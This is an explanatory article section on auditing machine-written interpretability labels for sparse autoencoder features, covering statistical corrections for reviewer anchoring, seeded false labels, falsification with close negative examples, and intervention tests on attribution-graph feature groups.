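The audit makes it possible to correct the approval rate for all 10,000 labels. Counting a match with the machine as 1 and anything else as 0,

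estimate = mean aided verdict over all items + mean (blind − aided) over the subsample

In the example, this gives 81% minus 15 points, or 66%, as an estimate of the share of labels that would have matched a description by someone who hadn't seen the suggested label.

The blind result from the 300 features is also 66% here, so the researchers could have reported that without a correction. The correction is useful when the sample isn't quite typical. Suppose the 300 features happened to be easier than the rest, so that aided reviewers matched the machine on 84% of them and blind reviewers on 69%. The blind result would then be 69%, but the corrected result would still be 66%.

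Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the same formula to combine many cheap predictions from a machine with a few trusted measurements. Here the aided verdicts take the place of the predictions, and the blind verdicts that of the measurements. The formula is older than machine learning, since survey researchers know it as the difference estimator. Its 95% margin of error is

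1.96 × √(variance of (blind − aided) / n + variance of aided verdicts / N)

where n is the size of the subsample and N is the total number of items. In the example, the difference is −1 for 60 features, +1 for 15 and 0 for the rest, which gives a margin of about 5.5 points. If seeing the label had added 45 matches and removed none, the margin would be about 4 points. Anyone who ignored the problem and treated the 10,000 aided verdicts as independent evidence would report 81% with a margin of less than one point.

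The aided verdicts don't always improve the estimate. The 300 blind verdicts alone have a margin of 5.4 points, so in this example the correction is no more precise than ignoring the other 9,700 features. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this weakness by choosing how much weight to give the predictions:

estimate = blind mean in the subsample + λ × (aided mean over all items − aided mean in the subsample)

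The estimate uses only the blind verdicts when λ is 0 and the original formula when λ is 1. The best value in the example is a little under 0.5, which reduces the margin to 4.9 points.

With the original formula, narrowing the margin to three points would take about 1,040 blind verdicts in the example, or about 580 if all the shifts went towards the machine. At five minutes per description, that is roughly 87 or 48 hours for one person. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning such studies, and warns that researchers who treat predictions as trusted labels will underestimate the sample they need.

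### What the correction assumes

Basic prediction-powered inference assumes that the checked and unchecked items come from the same population and that the predictions don't depend on the checked answers. In an audit, aided reviewers therefore must not learn which features are in the sample or what the blind reviewers wrote. If they took more care over the audited features, the correction estimated from those features would be too small for the rest.

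A related method, design-based supervised learning (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023, *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*), lets researchers make some items more likely to be checked than others. It requires only that they know each item's chance of being selected for checking and that this chance is never zero. The method then weights each difference between a trusted label and a prediction by the inverse of that chance.

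Suppose a published argument relies on 500 of the 10,000 features. The researchers could audit 100 of these and 200 of the other 9,500. Each difference in the first group would stand for 5 features, and each one in the second for 47.5. This gives them more information about the 500 features without biasing the overall estimate. But if they audit only disputed labels, they can't use weighting to estimate how many undisputed labels are wrong.

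Auditing only the most important features would also be a poor substitute for a random draw. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much the network's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in another autoencoder trained on the same network, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Much of the activity in these models lies along one dominant direction, which each autoencoder divides among different features. Results from an audit of the top 50 might therefore generalize poorly to the other features, or to another autoencoder trained in the same way.

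Egami and colleagues designed their method for studies that use labels in later statistical analyses, where even a small error rate can cause problems. In one of their simulations, the machine's labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only 40% of the time. The errors didn't cancel out because they were related to the variables under study. The same could happen in a study that compares "semantic" and "syntactic" features if the labelling model is more likely to wrongly call a feature semantic in some layers than in others.

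Both methods treat the trusted labels as correct, but a blind description can also be wrong. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) is about this problem. If aided reviewers matched the machine more often because its label helped them notice a real pattern that reviewers who hadn't seen it missed, the correction would remove this improvement along with the anchoring. The 66% is therefore an estimate of independent agreement, and the share of correct labels could be higher or lower.

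### Planting a similar feature's label

Another way to test reviewers is to give some features false labels and count how many of those labels they approve. The simplest method is to swap labels between features at random, but these errors are too easy to spot. Hardly anyone would accept "Arabic script" for the buffer feature. A reviewer who rejected every random swap might still accept the subtler mistakes that a pipeline makes.

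A seeded check instead gives a feature the label of a similar one. The researchers can look for a second feature that is active on many, but not all, of the same texts. For example, they might give the feature for "Hates" in film titles the label of one for "Hates" in song titles. Reviewers can find the mistake only if they read the examples closely.

The main difficulty is that the neighbour's label may be true of both features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed 722 features that people had labelled in two language models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. Swapping labels within that group would change nothing, so a reviewer who approved the result would be right.

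Labels would probably repeat less often in a random sample of features, because many of the most common labels in McCann's data are about grammatical number, such as "plural subjects" and "promotes singular verbs". McCann expects machine-written labels to have the same problem at least as badly, but did not test this.

The researchers should therefore confirm that each planted label is false, by finding texts that fit it but don't activate the feature. Suppose they plant 40 labels and reviewers approve 18, or 45%. Further tests show that six of the planted labels also describe their new features, and reviewers had approved all six. That leaves 12 approvals of 34 false labels, or 35%. If reviewers keep every right label, the earlier formula for correcting approval rates converts an 81% approval rate to an estimate that 71% of the labels are right when w is 0.35, but only 65% when it is 0.45.

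With only 34 false labels, w could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 52%, so a useful check needs many more. It also needs descriptions of the same features from people who haven't seen the labels, to separate anchoring from mistakes people would have made anyway. If those people wrote something equivalent to the false label for 4 of the 34 features, the adoption rate would be (12 − 4) / (34 − 4), or 27%.

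A neighbour's label also represents only one kind of error. Researchers could imitate a label that is too narrow by basing one only on a feature's strongest examples, such as the narrow buffer label, and a label that is too broad by removing a necessary condition from a correct one. They should also record every planted label and remove them all afterwards, so that an approved fake doesn't end up in a public database.

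### Trying to prove a label wrong

Researchers can also test whether a label predicts what the feature does, instead of asking people to approve it. Detection scoring already does this, but its negative examples are often too easy to rule out. Suppose a feature activates on the phrase "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". A scorer uses the label to judge which of ten texts activate the feature. Five do, and the other five are random texts that don't. The random texts are unlikely to mention belts, so the scorer probably gets all ten right. If the five inactive texts are instead about seat belts and leather belts, the scorer wrongly accepts all of them and gets only five right.

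*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) introduced a way to find such close negatives by searching for sentences similar to those that activate a feature. These sentences were better at exposing false explanations and revealed biases in existing methods, which tended to produce explanations that were too broad. Splitting explanations into components and refining them over several rounds also improved their quality.

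Even close negatives may not show whether a label distinguishes a feature from its neighbours. McCann proposes a test in which a judge sees two texts, one that activates only the labelled feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and uses the label to match each text to its feature. If the label "plural nouns" were equally true of both features, it would score about 0.5, no better than guessing. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the test would take about 32 times as much work as an ordinary detection score, and McCann has not yet tried it on a set of machine-written labels.

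In a follow-up study, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to falsify a more ambitious claim, that certain features represent reasoning. For each set-up, they selected the 100 features that best separated step-by-step reasoning from other text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature, such as "wait" or "let", into texts that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of models, layers and datasets, this made 45–90% of the features significantly more active.

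For features that didn't respond to inserted words, a language model wrote counterexamples to the label "reasoning", such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine in the style of someone thinking aloud. The model also rephrased reasoning passages so that they kept their meaning but no longer activated the feature. None of the features analysed met the researchers' criteria for representing reasoning. A reviewer who saw only the strongest examples, all from reasoning passages, would have had little reason to reject the label.

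The criteria were strict, however. A feature had to stay inactive on texts that merely sounded like reasoning and stay active when the style changed. The researchers also inserted words in several ways and classified each feature by the largest effect, so a large effect from any one method could make a feature fail. The results are good evidence against calling these features pure representations of reasoning, but a feature that often responds to reasoning could still be useful to someone who knows its exceptions.

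Negative examples in a prediction test can show that a label is too broad, but they can't show that a feature stays inactive on new texts that should activate it. Tian and colleagues found this problem in a minority of features with high-scoring labels. Tests based on when a feature is active also miss its effects on the output, so Paulo and colleagues developed a score based on changing the feature's activity. This score accounted for features that the other scores had missed.

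### Testing group labels by changing the model's answer

Interventions can also test the names of supernodes, the groups of features in an attribution graph. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) presents a method for naming these groups without using the features' existing labels. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model writes a few prompts with a similar structure but different content. A program records where each feature is active in them, then uses fixed rules to give the feature a role and a name.

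One feature was active on "is" in the original prompt, so it looked like a detector for that word. In the other prompts it was active on "is", "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", so the method named it "Say (capital)". The method grouped 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes, including "Texas" and "Say (Austin)".

If the names are right, changing these groups should change the answer in a predictable way. In one test, the answer to the original prompt was Indianapolis. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features named for Indiana and its capital and strengthened those named for Minnesota and its capital, and the answer changed to the beginning of "St. Paul". They repeated this for other states and for three more kinds of question. They made 44,596 interventions in all, or 45,596 according to the abstract of a workshop version, *Automated Attribution Graph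 Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. The table shows how often the new answer appeared.

| Question | Pairs tested | Named groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a US state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

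The random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the named groups. The last column shows results for features with a similar total influence on the graph, chosen without regard to their names. Neither came close to the named groups on the first three questions, so the names contain information about what the features do.

The success rates overstate how well the names alone predict a result. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each pair, searched for a better strength when the first one failed, and counted a pair as a success if any attempt worked. Someone who chose one combination and one strength in advance would succeed less often. The random and influential features also got repeated attempts, so the extra attempts can't explain the large gaps between the columns.

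The method's groups did about as well as human-made ones in a small comparison. With Texas as the target, they changed the answer to Austin for 40 of 49 other states, compared with 38 for the human-made groups. People had labelled only the Dallas graph, so the method supplied the groups for the other 49 states in both cases. This kind of test is useful for studying anchoring because people's groups succeed only if changing them has the predicted effect, whether or not those people had seen machine-written labels.

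A successful swap doesn't show that every feature in a group has the right name, since a few correct features may be enough to change the answer. The names also apply only to the prompts under study. A feature in the "Texas" group might respond to something else in other texts, and Birardi and Paulo deliberately allow for this. All four kinds of question involve recalling facts in two steps, and all the results come from one small model.

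Prediction tests on single features could help show whether the machine's suggestions corrected the aided reviewer or misled them, which a disagreement audit leaves open. In the invented audit, the aided reviewer matched the machine on 60 features where the first blind person didn't. Researchers could test both descriptions of each of these features on new texts, including close negatives. If the machine's label predicted activity better for most features, its suggestions were mainly correcting people, and 66% would probably be too low an estimate of its accuracy. If the blind descriptions usually predicted better, the reviewer had mostly adopted the machine's mistakes. The researchers should repeat the test with different draws of texts, because van der Ben and colleagues found that a new draw could change a single feature's score almost completely.
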